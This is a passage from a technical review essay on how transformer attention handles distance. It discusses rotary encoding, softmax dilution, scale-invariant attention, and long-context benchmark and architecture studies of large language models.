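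Wu and colleagues take a middle position. They assume that a head uses only the slowest pair, that queries and keys start out nearly aligned, and that the pair makes less than half a turn over the whole sequence. The weights then shrink roughly as $e^{-c\,d^2\theta^2}$. With $\theta$ at 1/10,000 and a distance of 1,000 tokens, the exponent is only $-0.01c$, so the decay is very mild unless $c$ is large. *LLM Biases* (2026) makes no such assumptions and concludes that rotary encoding can produce a positional bias, but not necessarily one towards recent or early tokens. The fairest summary seems to be that the encoding lets a head weight tokens by distance, but whether it favours nearby ones depends on the queries and keys it has learned.

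Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, prove that as the context grows, the probability that rotary attention favours a nearer position over a much more distant one approaches 0.5. Attention also becomes inconsistent about content, because the probability that a key scoring higher than another at one position will score lower at a different position also approaches 0.5.

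The problem comes from the spread of wavelengths. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that with a base of 500,000 and 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 turns, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. The fast pairs then act almost like random noise, which can reverse a preference between two tokens. The slow pairs keep preferences stable but can't distinguish adjacent positions. A larger base slows most of the pairs, so it makes preferences based on content more stable but positions harder to distinguish. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for a given context length, and *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) adds a maximum, beyond which the smallest rotations are lost to limited numerical precision.

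### What training does with the distances

Barbero and colleagues examined which wavelengths Gemma 7B uses. Most heads relied mainly on the slow pairs, which are the least sensitive to distance. A few relied on the fastest pairs and attended almost entirely to the current token or the one before it. A single head without positional encoding provably cannot attend this way in every sequence, because its scores are all equal when the same token is repeated throughout.

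If rotary encoding's main benefit were decay over long distances, removing its longest wavelengths should hurt performance. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training models with 2 billion parameters from scratch. Stopping the rotation of the slowest quarter of the pairs lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.463 to 4.441 and made almost no difference on a second dataset. Removing the encoding altogether raised perplexity to 4.859. The models benefited from rotary encoding but not from its longest wavelengths, at least with a context of 8,000 tokens.

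Positional encodings help partly by making a model learn faster. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) point out that token vectors are all nearly alike at the start of training, so without an encoding, attention is almost uniform and the gradient towards any positional pattern is small. They measured larger gradients with rotary encoding towards two patterns, attention to the current token and attention to the previous one.

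Gelberg and colleagues also trained a model for 14,000 steps with rotary encoding, then 2,000 without it. This model matched one that had the encoding for all 16,000 steps and did better than one that never had it. So the encoding matters most during training, and afterwards the causal mask can supply the order. The encoding is an inductive bias that makes positional patterns easier to learn. But the researchers measured gradients only for two very local patterns, so it is unclear whether the encoding makes distant patterns equally easy to learn.

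After training, attention treats near and distant tokens differently. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on 512-token sequences, then gave them sequences in which one token filled every position after the start marker, so that differences in attention score came from position, not content. Averaged over all layers and heads, the scores fell with distance over the nearest tokens, then rose again towards the beginning of the sequence. Learned encodings, rotary encoding and KERPLE, a relative of ALiBi with learnable parameters, all produced this U-shape. Chen and colleagues left out ALiBi because its fixed penalty forces the scores to decline with distance.

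In the rotary model, they traced the U-shape to pairs with wavelengths of 512 to 1,024 tokens, which make between half a turn and a full turn over the training length. A pair that makes one full turn starts out aligned, points the opposite way in the middle of the sequence, and is aligned again at the end. This can't be the whole explanation, because models with the other two encodings show the same shape.

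The training data also affect which positions a network favours. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a retrieval task in which the relevant item was always first or last. With sinusoidal or rotary encoding, the networks learned to favour both ends. With only a causal mask, they learned to favour the beginning but not the end.

### Languages without local information

Ordinary text contains many more short dependencies than long ones, so a model trained on it may favour nearby tokens only because they are usually more informative. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* by using artificial languages in which the nearest tokens carry no information about the next one.

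The languages have six letters, a to f, and their sentences consist of three-letter groups. A "generator" is a family of six groups with the same pattern, such as abc, bcd, cde, def, efa and fab. The first letter of each group is random, and it determines the other two. To make a sentence, the researchers drew groups from several generators and arranged them in one of two ways:

- In the control language, they wrote out all the groups from one generator, then all the groups from the next.
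- In the antilocal language, they interleaved the generators and took one letter from each in turn.

Suppose one generator produces bcd and another produces eae. The control sentence is "bcdeae" and the antilocal one is "becade". In the antilocal sentence, the c depends on the b two places back, not on the e between them. With $k+1$ generators, the nearest letter in an antilocal sentence that helps predict the next one is $k+1$ places back. Both arrangements contain the same letters and are equally predictable overall, with a minimum loss of about $\tfrac13\ln 6 \approx 0.597$ per token.

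For each language, McInnerney and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from random weights on 80,000 sentences of about 1,000 tokens each. They varied $k$ from 1 to 8 and repeated the training with three random seeds. Every model came within 1% of the minimum loss, so greater distance slowed learning but did not prevent it. During roughly the first 5,000 steps, losses on the antilocal languages were much higher than on the controls, and for long periods they were no better than guessing. The delay generally grew with $k$.

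The researchers repeated the experiment with DeBERTa-v3, a model that fills in hidden tokens using the context on both sides. It learned the antilocal languages about as quickly as the controls. Larger values of $k$ slowed its learning slightly, but learning also slowed on the controls, probably because more generators mean more patterns to learn. McInnerney and colleagues conclude that DeBERTa's locality bias is quite weak, if it has one at all.

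The paper suggests that GPT-2's bias may come from predicting tokens in order. But GPT-2 and DeBERTa also handle position differently. GPT-2 adds learned position vectors to the token vectors, while DeBERTa keeps position and content separate in every layer. We can't tell from the experiment which difference matters.

BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in hidden tokens, never did better than guessing. McInnerney and colleagues suspect that these models' first layer starts with nearly uniform attention, so every token receives the same mixture of the whole sentence. That mixture contains almost no useful information, because all six letters are about equally common in every sentence. GPT-2 avoids this because its mask gives each token a different set of predecessors. If they are right, starting with uniform attention kept BERT and RoBERTa from learning the task at all, even though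 both had positional encodings.

The results provide little evidence about long ranges, since the nearest useful letter was never more than nine places back. The antilocal languages also differ from the controls in that their dependencies cross, so a model must track several unfinished groups at once. This could explain some of the delay.

### Dilution

Long sequences cause another problem, which comes from the softmax and would remain even if a model represented distance perfectly. Dilution is the fall in the weight of one relevant token as more tokens compete with it. If its score is 5 above the scores of all $n-1$ others, its weight is

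$$\alpha = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1} \approx \frac{148}{148 + n - 1}$$

| Tokens in the sequence | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

The result would be the same even if the relevant token were right next to the query. To keep a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 tokens, the token would need a lead of about 9.6 instead of 5. The lead has to grow by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ each time the sequence becomes ten times as long. Training only on short sequences doesn't push a model to learn such large leads.

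A common correction, LogN scaling, multiplies every score by $s\log N$, where $N$ is the length of the sequence and $s$ is a constant that the model usually learns. A token whose original score is higher than each of the others by $\Delta$ then gets $e^{s\Delta\log N} = N^{s\Delta}$ times the weight of each other token. With $s = 0.4$ and a lead of 5, this ratio is $N^2$, far larger than the number of other tokens, so the token's weight is 0.99 among 100 tokens and 0.9999 among 10,000. If the lead is less than $1/s$, or 2.5 here, the weight still shrinks as the sequence grows.

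This scaling sharpens attention but treats all distances alike, so the local context still loses its share as the sequence grows, as Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025) point out in *Scale-invariant attention*. If scores have the same distribution at every distance, each token's expected weight in a sequence of $N$ tokens is $1/N$, whatever the multiplier. The last 100 tokens then receive an expected 10% of the attention in a sequence of 1,000 tokens and 1% in one of 10,000. Scaling concentrates attention on fewer tokens, but most of them will be distant because most tokens in a long sequence are distant.

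### Scale-invariant attention

Anson and colleagues propose two conditions that attention over long contexts should meet. They divide the past into ranges of 10 to 100 tokens ago, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and so on.

- **Scale-invariant total attention.** Each range should get roughly the same total attention, so that the thousands of distant tokens don't crowd out the nearby ones.
- **Scale-invariant sparsity.** The number of tokens that receive attention should not grow in proportion to the size of the range. In the strong version it stays constant, for example at 8 tokens in every range. In the weak version it may grow, but more slowly than the range does.

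The first condition holds if the expected weight of a token $t$ places back, before normalisation, is proportional to $1/(t/\tau + 1)$ for some constant $\tau$. At distances well beyond $\tau$, the weight is roughly proportional to $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over any tenfold range is about $\ln 10$.

To achieve this, Anson and colleagues multiply each score by one number and add another, and both numbers depend on distance:

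$$s'_t = a_t\, s_t + m_t, \qquad a_t^2 = 1 + 2\ln\!\left(\frac{t}{\tau}+1\right), \qquad m_t = -2\ln\!\left(\frac{t}{\tau}+1\right)$$

They derive these formulas on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They set $\tau$ to 10, so scores within the last few tokens hardly change. Further back, the negative $m_t$ lowers the scores of ordinary tokens, while the multiplier $a_t$ lets exceptional ones stand out:

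| Tokens back | $a_t$ | $m_t$ | A score of 0 becomes | A score of 3 becomes | A score of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −1.39 | −1.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 2.41 | −4.80 | −4.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.20 | −9.23 | −9.2 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | −13.82 | −13.8 | −2.3 | 5.4 |

ALiBi's penalty grows in proportion to distance, while this penalty grows only with the logarithm of distance. In a sequence of 10,000 tokens, the last 100 receive on average about 35% of the total weight ($\ln 11/\ln 1001$), instead of the 1% they would get under equal weighting. The penalty favors nearby tokens but adds no coarser units, so it addresses the missing prior over distance without changing the "single-scale bias". The average weight falls with distance at about the same rate as the kernel of SGConv, the convolution that did well on the Long Range Arena.

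Anson and colleagues prove that the transformed scores meet the condition on total attention. For sparsity, they prove only a related property. In simulations, the weak version of the sparsity condition seemed to hold, but the strong version did not.

They then trained GPT-2-style models with 162 million parameters on web text in sequences of 4,096 tokens and tested them on longer ones without further training. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the models to find three "needles", sentences that state a city's magic number, in unrelated text. Lower is better for loss:

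| Method | Loss, 4k | Loss, 16k | Loss, 64k | Needles, 4k | Needles, 16k | Needles, 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 3.261 | 3.936 | 5.260 | 96.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotary without slow pairs | 3.260 | 3.984 | 5.735 | 96.6% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Rotary with LogN | 3.260 | 3.273 | 3.378 | 96.5% | 27.6% | 6.4% |
| Rotary without slow pairs, with LogN | 3.256 | 3.262 | 3.317 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
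| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.272 | 3.270 | 95.7% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Scale-invariant | 3.244 | 3.235 | 3.247 | 96.5% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

(The scale-invariant model also uses rotary encoding without the slow pairs. With the full encoding, the transformation did not work well on longer sequences.)

ALiBi's loss stays low at 64,000 tokens, but the model finds almost none of the needles. Nearby text is enough to predict most words, so a strong preference for recent tokens keeps the loss low even though the model fails to use distant ones.

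The model that combines LogN with the shortened rotary encoding still finds 93.9% of the needles at 64,000 tokens, although LogN treats all distances alike. Neither change is enough without the other. So the failure at long lengths comes mostly from dilution and unfamiliar slow rotations, and a model can avoid most of that failure without preferring nearby tokens. Making the correction depend on distance raises needle-test accuracy by 3 percentage points and lowers the loss by 0.07.

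The losses at 4,096 tokens better show how much scale-blindness hurts performance, because there the test length matches the training length. The scale-invariant model's loss is 0.016 lower than with the same encoding without the transformation, so its perplexity is about 1.6% lower. This gain is small, but far larger than the variation between seeds. Anson and colleagues also found lower losses when they trained and tested at 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and with a model of 304 million parameters, but they did not test larger models.

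### Which kind of blindness remains

Cirrincione's architectural claim is fully true only of self-attention without position information. ALiBi builds in a preference for nearby tokens. Rotary encoding gives an untrained model no general preference of this kind, but it represents distances in a form that helps the model learn one. A model with learned encodings has to learn the distances as well.

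Trained attention usually distinguishes near from far, as it clearly does in the models that Chen and colleagues and Barbero and colleagues examined. The exceptions are models whose training never moved attention away from its uniform start. BERT may have been one on the artificial languages, and the from-scratch Transformers on the Long Range Arena did little better with trained attention than with random attention. Scale-blindness is therefore best understood as a property of attention before training, and its main effect is slower or less reliable learning. Dilution, by contrast, can affect even a model that has learned distances well, particularly on sequences longer than those it trained on.

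## Does the problem appear in large language models?

Developers train large language models on far more data than the Long Range Arena allows, so the missing prior over distance should hurt their performance less. If scale-blindness still limited them, they should do worst when an answer depends on both nearby and distant text. Several tests come close to measuring this, although most of them vary other factors as well as distance.

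### Spacing between relevant pieces

Earlier tests placed a single fact at different positions in a long text. Models often missed facts in the middle, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined questions that need several facts. Its benchmark, LongPiBench, has three tasks: finding the rows of a table that match a query, completing a program using documentation, and finding the Wikipedia passages that answer a question. Each question has about ten relevant pieces among many irrelevant ones, and the models received about 32,000 tokens.

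To test absolute position, Tian and colleagues kept the ten pieces together and moved the block through 16 positions, from the start of the input to the end. To test spacing, they spread the pieces out in 16 steps. The gap between neighbouring pieces at step $l$ is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{L}{n-1}\cdot\frac{l-1}{N-1}$$

where $L$ is the length of the input, $n$ is the number of pieces (10) and $N$ is the number of steps (16). In an input of 32,000 tokens the gap is 0 at the first step, about 237 tokens at the second and about 3,556 at the last, where the pieces span the whole input. The position of the first piece was random.

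The study tested nine models of the time, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. Most coped well with changes in the absolute position of relevant information. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still tended to miss information in the middle of the input, but the one with 14 billion did so much less. Changes in the spacing between relevant pieces hurt performance. In the two retrieval tasks, the share of relevant pieces that the models found fell steeply over the first few increases in spacing and then more slowly. In the programming task, performance fluctuated by 20 to 30%. Larger models scored slightly higher but showed the same trend.

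A residual effect of absolute position probably doesn't explain the decline. With a random starting position, the pieces cover the input evenly on average both when they form one block and when they span the whole text. They concentrate near the middle only at intermediate spacings, so if the model's only problem were overlooking information in the middle, its performance should recover at the widest spacing.

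The decline with spacing shows that trained models treat near and distant text differently, in a way that hurts them here. A scale-blind model would show no such decline, because by the order-independence argument, moving the rows of a table apart would leave its output unchanged. These results therefore support Cirrincione less than they appear to. The table task also requires little combining of information across ranges, since whether a row matches the query doesn't depend on the other rows.

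Most of the decline comes early, when the gaps between relevant rows grow from nothing to a modest size, and much larger gaps add relatively little. Breaking up the block of relevant rows seems to matter more than the distance between them. Perhaps a model that has found one relevant row can move directly to the next when they are adjacent. Nobody has confirmed this, and Tian and colleagues say they can't explain either kind of bias.

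GPT-4o mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse when the question came only after the text than when it came before it. The causal mask is the likely reason. When the question comes last, the table's tokens can't attend to it, so the model can't pick out the matching rows while processing the table. Adding a preference for nearby tokens would not change that.

### Learning facts from short biographies

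Distance can also matter while a model learns. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*, took pretrained models and trained them further on artificial biographies. Each biography gives a name, then five facts in a fixed order. Afterwards, they asked the models questions such as when a person was born. The table shows how many answers matched exactly, in per cent:

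| Model | Birth date | City | University | Subject | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 82 | 91 | 20 | 34 | 9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 98 | 95 | 36 | 73 | 66 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 98 | 99 | 12 | 54 | 15 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 99 | 100 | 51 | 89 | 63 |

The models learned the two facts nearest the name well and the others much less reliably. Changing the order of the facts produced the same trend, so the kind of fact is not the main reason for the difference. Distance from the name doesn't fully explain it either, because every model learned the subject better than the university, even though the university comes before it.

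Gao and colleagues then looked at where the models attended just before the employer's name. The models gave the most weight to the words that introduce the employer, then to the other facts between the person's name and the employer's, such as the birth date and city. The smaller models gave the person's name hardly any attention, and the larger ones gave it a little more.

They suggest two causes, overfitting to the distracting facts and a decay of attention with distance that is supposedly built into rotary encoding. The counterexamples to rotary decay make the second cause doubtful, especially since a biography is only five short sentences long. Either cause would be a bias towards nearby tokens, not a lack of preference.

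Gao and colleagues deleted random tokens from the training text, but made deletion less likely for tokens that a large model attends to more than a small one does. Both small and large models then memorised more facts, with no change to their architecture. This fits the overfitting explanation, but deleting tokens also shortens the distance between the name and the fact, which could also explain the improvement.

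### MRCR and GraphWalks

Models have improved a great deal since 2024. Many announcements of new models now include two harder tests, which OpenAI introduced in 2025.

In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the input is a long conversation that contains several nearly identical requests and answers. In CodingFleet's example, the conversation contains eight poems on the same topic, and the model has to return the fourth. The model must find a poem on the topic and also work out its position among the similar poems, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart.

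GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between the nodes of a network. In the "Parents" version, the model has to find every node that links to a given node. In the breadth-first search (BFS) version, it starts from one node and follows links outwards for several steps. If one line links A to B and a line 100,000 tokens later links B to C, the model needs both lines to get from A to C. Each link is a short-range relation between neighbouring tokens, but the path joins links from all over the input. The BFS version therefore mixes short and long ranges in much the way Cirrincione has in mind.

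These are scores at two input lengths, which are given in thousands (K) or millions (M) of tokens. The MRCR scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026. The GraphWalks scores come from the website Agentpedia, which attributes them to Anthropic's June 2026 system card.

| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight look-alikes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
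| MRCR, eight look-alikes | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
| GraphWalks, BFS | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, BFS | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |

MRCR scores rose quickly. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports that, with inputs of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 78.3%. GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved the test. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the best current scores may be higher.

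Models are further from a perfect score on GraphWalks. For breadth-first search (BFS) on inputs of more than 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. Scores also fall as inputs grow, by 12 points for Mythos 5 and 18 for Opus 4.8.

However, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the Parents version with a million tokens, compared with 79.4 on BFS. Parents also requires the model to find links anywhere in the input, but in only one step. If attention failed over long distances, the Parents score should be low too. The larger difficulty seems to be chaining several searches, because missing one link early on means missing everything reached through it.

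The scores show that current models can combine information over very long ranges, but they provide little evidence about how attention contributes. Neither company describes the attention design behind these results. A model that reasons in writing can also record the links it finds, which puts them close together in its text for the next step. OpenAI reports the best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so its figures measure the whole system.

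### How much training data changes the scores

Open models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep the architecture and change only the training. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ACC* with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model.

Their data come from AI agents, which solve problems over many turns by searching the web, opening files or querying databases. In ordinary training on these records, the model learns to predict the agent's next action and final answer but not the text that the tools returned. The best clue to the next action is usually the latest tool result, so the model gets little practice in using older ones. Su, Fang and colleagues rearranged the records as follows:

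1. They collected the web pages, source files or tables that the agent needed for its answer.
2. For web searches and software repairs, they added distractors, such as search results the agent had never opened.
3. They shuffled the documents and joined them into one context of up to 128,000 tokens.
4. They trained the model to answer the original question directly from this context, with written reasoning but no tools.

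This gave 10,802 training examples. The scores below are percentages. The MRCR version has two or four look-alikes instead of eight, so its scores aren't comparable with the frontier scores.

| Model and extra training | MRCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no extra training | 50.2 | 69.9 |
| Web searches, ordinary agent training | 42.2 | 57.9 |
| Web searches, rearranged | 58.3 | 44.8 |
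| Software repairs, rearranged | 54.8 | 50.7 |
| Database queries, rearranged | 56.4 | 75.5 |
| All three, rearranged | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, no extra training | 67.5 | 76.6 |

With all three kinds of data, the model gained 18 points on MRCR and almost 8 on GraphWalks, and matched a model with nearly eight times as many parameters. The ordinary agent training lowered its scores on both tests. QwenLong-L1.5, another version of the 30-billion-parameter model, reached 92.3% on MRCR after longer training that included reinforcement learning. Training alone can therefore change this architecture's MRCR score by 42 points, which is more than the gap between most models compared on that test.

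The improvement may be narrower than "long-range ability" suggests. Web searches raised the MRCR score by 8 points and lowered the GraphWalks score by 25, so the two tests measure different skills. Su, Fang and colleagues print an example from the database records in which the model has to follow a chain of referrals between users, which is close to the GraphWalks task. They checked that their training questions didn't resemble those of four general benchmarks, but they didn't check them against MRCR or GraphWalks. On four other long-context benchmarks, the gains were only 0.3 to 1.5 points.

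They also compared how far attention reached before and after training in the three layers that changed most on each task, which were different for each task. On GraphWalks, the trained model gave relatively more weight to both nearby and very distant tokens. On MRCR, it gave relatively more weight to nearby tokens and kept its long-range pattern. The model apparently learned to switch between local and global processing from about 11,000 examples in addition to its pretraining, without the structural prior that Cirrincione asks for.

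Scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to attention. The open model gpt-oss-120B got 38.0% on MRCR in the same comparison, largely because the test software often failed to parse the model's conversation format.

### Twenty-six models with different architectures

Architecture can still make a large difference when the training is the same. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained a set of 26 language models called OlmPool, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All of them learned from the same 140 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 or 8,192, then from another 10 billion tokens in sequences of about 64,000. Bertsch and colleagues varied four design choices, all of which occur in the Llama, Qwen or Olmo families:

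- **Normalisation.** Some models rescale queries and keys to a standard size before computing scores, which makes training more stable. Bertsch and colleagues also varied whether each layer normalises its input or its output.
- **Shared keys and values.** In grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads use the same keys and values, which saves memory. A typical model has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values.
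- **Sliding windows.** Three out of four layers let each token attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens.
- **Length of the pretraining sequences.** Shorter sequences make training faster.

The main measure was HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks such as question answering and retrieval. With 32,000 tokens of input, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4, although their results on short texts had been similar. Training loss before the long-context phase explained only 29% of the variation in HELMET scores. Like ALiBi, which had low loss but missed needles (facts planted in a long text), some models predicted well on average but used distant text poorly.

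Normalisation had the largest effect of any single choice. Removing the rescaling of queries and keys from the Olmo 3 design, and normalising each layer's input instead of its output, raised the score by 6 points. The opposite change to the Llama 3 design lowered it by 3.8. Sharing keys and values also hurt. The Llama design scored 54.4 with 32 sets, 52.4 with the usual 8 and 49.1 with 4. (It did best with 16, at 56.4, but that model was slightly larger.)

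The formula for the rescaling suggests why it might be harmful:

$$\hat q_r = \gamma_r \cdot \frac{q_r}{\sqrt{(q_1^2 + \dots + q_d^2)/d}}$$

Here $q_r$ is one of the query's $d$ entries, and $\gamma_r$ is a factor that the model learns. The model rescales keys in the same way, with separate learned factors. If it rescales each head separately and the factors are 1, every query and key has length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so no score can exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$. For a head with 128 entries, the limit is about 11.3. To get a weight of 0.6 among 64,000 tokens, a relevant token must score about 11.5 higher than the rest, so even a perfect match would fall just short if the other tokens scored 0. The learned factors can raise the limit, but the rescaling plausibly makes dilution worse. Consistent with this, Bertsch and colleagues found that models with this rescaling gave less attention to a "needle" sentence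 hidden in a long document.

Neither the normalisation nor the sharing of keys depends on distance, so much of the variation in OlmPool comes from how sharply and flexibly attention can pick out tokens, wherever they are. The number of harmful choices in a design was the best single predictor of its HELMET score and explained 67% of the variation.

More training did not remove the differences. After 50 billion tokens of long-context training, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. In two designs that Bertsch and colleagues followed up to 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the gap stayed about the same. This suggests that training does not explain everything, at least for models of this size. But the Llama 3 design, among the best of the 26, uses full attention with rotary encoding in every layer, so it has neither a fixed preference for nearby tokens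 nor a second resolution.

### Sliding windows, cost and quality

Sliding windows are the only design choice in OlmPool that builds distance into the architecture. Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from 2025, combine many sliding-window layers with fewer full-attention layers. In a sliding-window layer, a token can get information from beyond the window only through nearer tokens that already carry it.

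The main reason for this design is cost. When a language model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. With 65,536 tokens, four layers of full attention store $4 \times 65{,}536 = 262{,}144$ sets. If three of the four layers need only the last 4,096 tokens, the total is

$$65{,}536 + 3 \times 4{,}096 = 77{,}824$$

or 30% as much. Sharing each set of keys and values among four heads reduces this to about 7%.

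Designs that compress distant context, such as the Kwai model's summary tokens, also aim to reduce computation. Su, Fang and colleagues describe Native Sparse Attention, which does not compare every pair of tokens, as a way to reduce complexity. Adding coarser units has sometimes improved accuracy in small models, but saving computation is reason enough to use them in large ones.

The effect of windows on quality depends on the rest of the design. According to Bertsch and colleagues, windows lowered the HELMET score by only 1.1 points in a model without shared keys and values, but by 9 points on average in models with them. The published results include three pairs of models that have the same initial weights and differ only in the windows. The table gives their HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens and their LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only tokens whose prediction requires distant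 context. Lower LongPPL is better.

| Rest of the design | HELMET, full attention | HELMET, windows | LongPPL, full attention | LongPPL, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design, shared keys and values | 52.4 | 44.8 | 3.57 | 4.66 |
| No sharing, rescaled queries and keys | 48.7 | 47.5 | 3.70 | 4.38 |
| The same, pretrained on 4,096-token sequences | 42.9 | 35.0 | 3.83 | 5.08 |

The small loss in the second pair could be noise, because four pairs of models that differ only in their random initial weights are between 1.2 and 4.5 HELMET points apart. The other two losses, almost 8 points each, are clearly larger than that.

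Neither model in the third pair shares keys and values, which counts against the idea that windows do serious harm only in combination with such sharing. A window of 4,096 tokens covers the whole of a 4,096-token sequence, so the two models should have been practically identical until the long-context phase. The whole gap must then have arisen during that phase, when the sequences grew longer and three quarters of the layers could not attend across their full length.

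LongPPL separates the designs more clearly than HELMET does. The 15 models with windows score between 4.23 and 5.21, and the 11 with full attention score between 3.41 and 3.85. The best model with windows beats most of the full-attention models on HELMET, but it is worse than every full-attention model at predicting the tokens that depend on distant text.

In all three pairs, windows lowered the HELMET score at 32,000 tokens and raised LongPPL. If large language models suffered mainly from the lack of a locality bias, we would expect windows to help at least some of these models. But a window also cuts off distant tokens completely in most layers, so these results are evidence against restricting attention and don't show whether a milder preference for nearby tokens would help. Scale-invariant attention applies such a preference, but its gains were measured in models far smaller than those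 in OlmPool.
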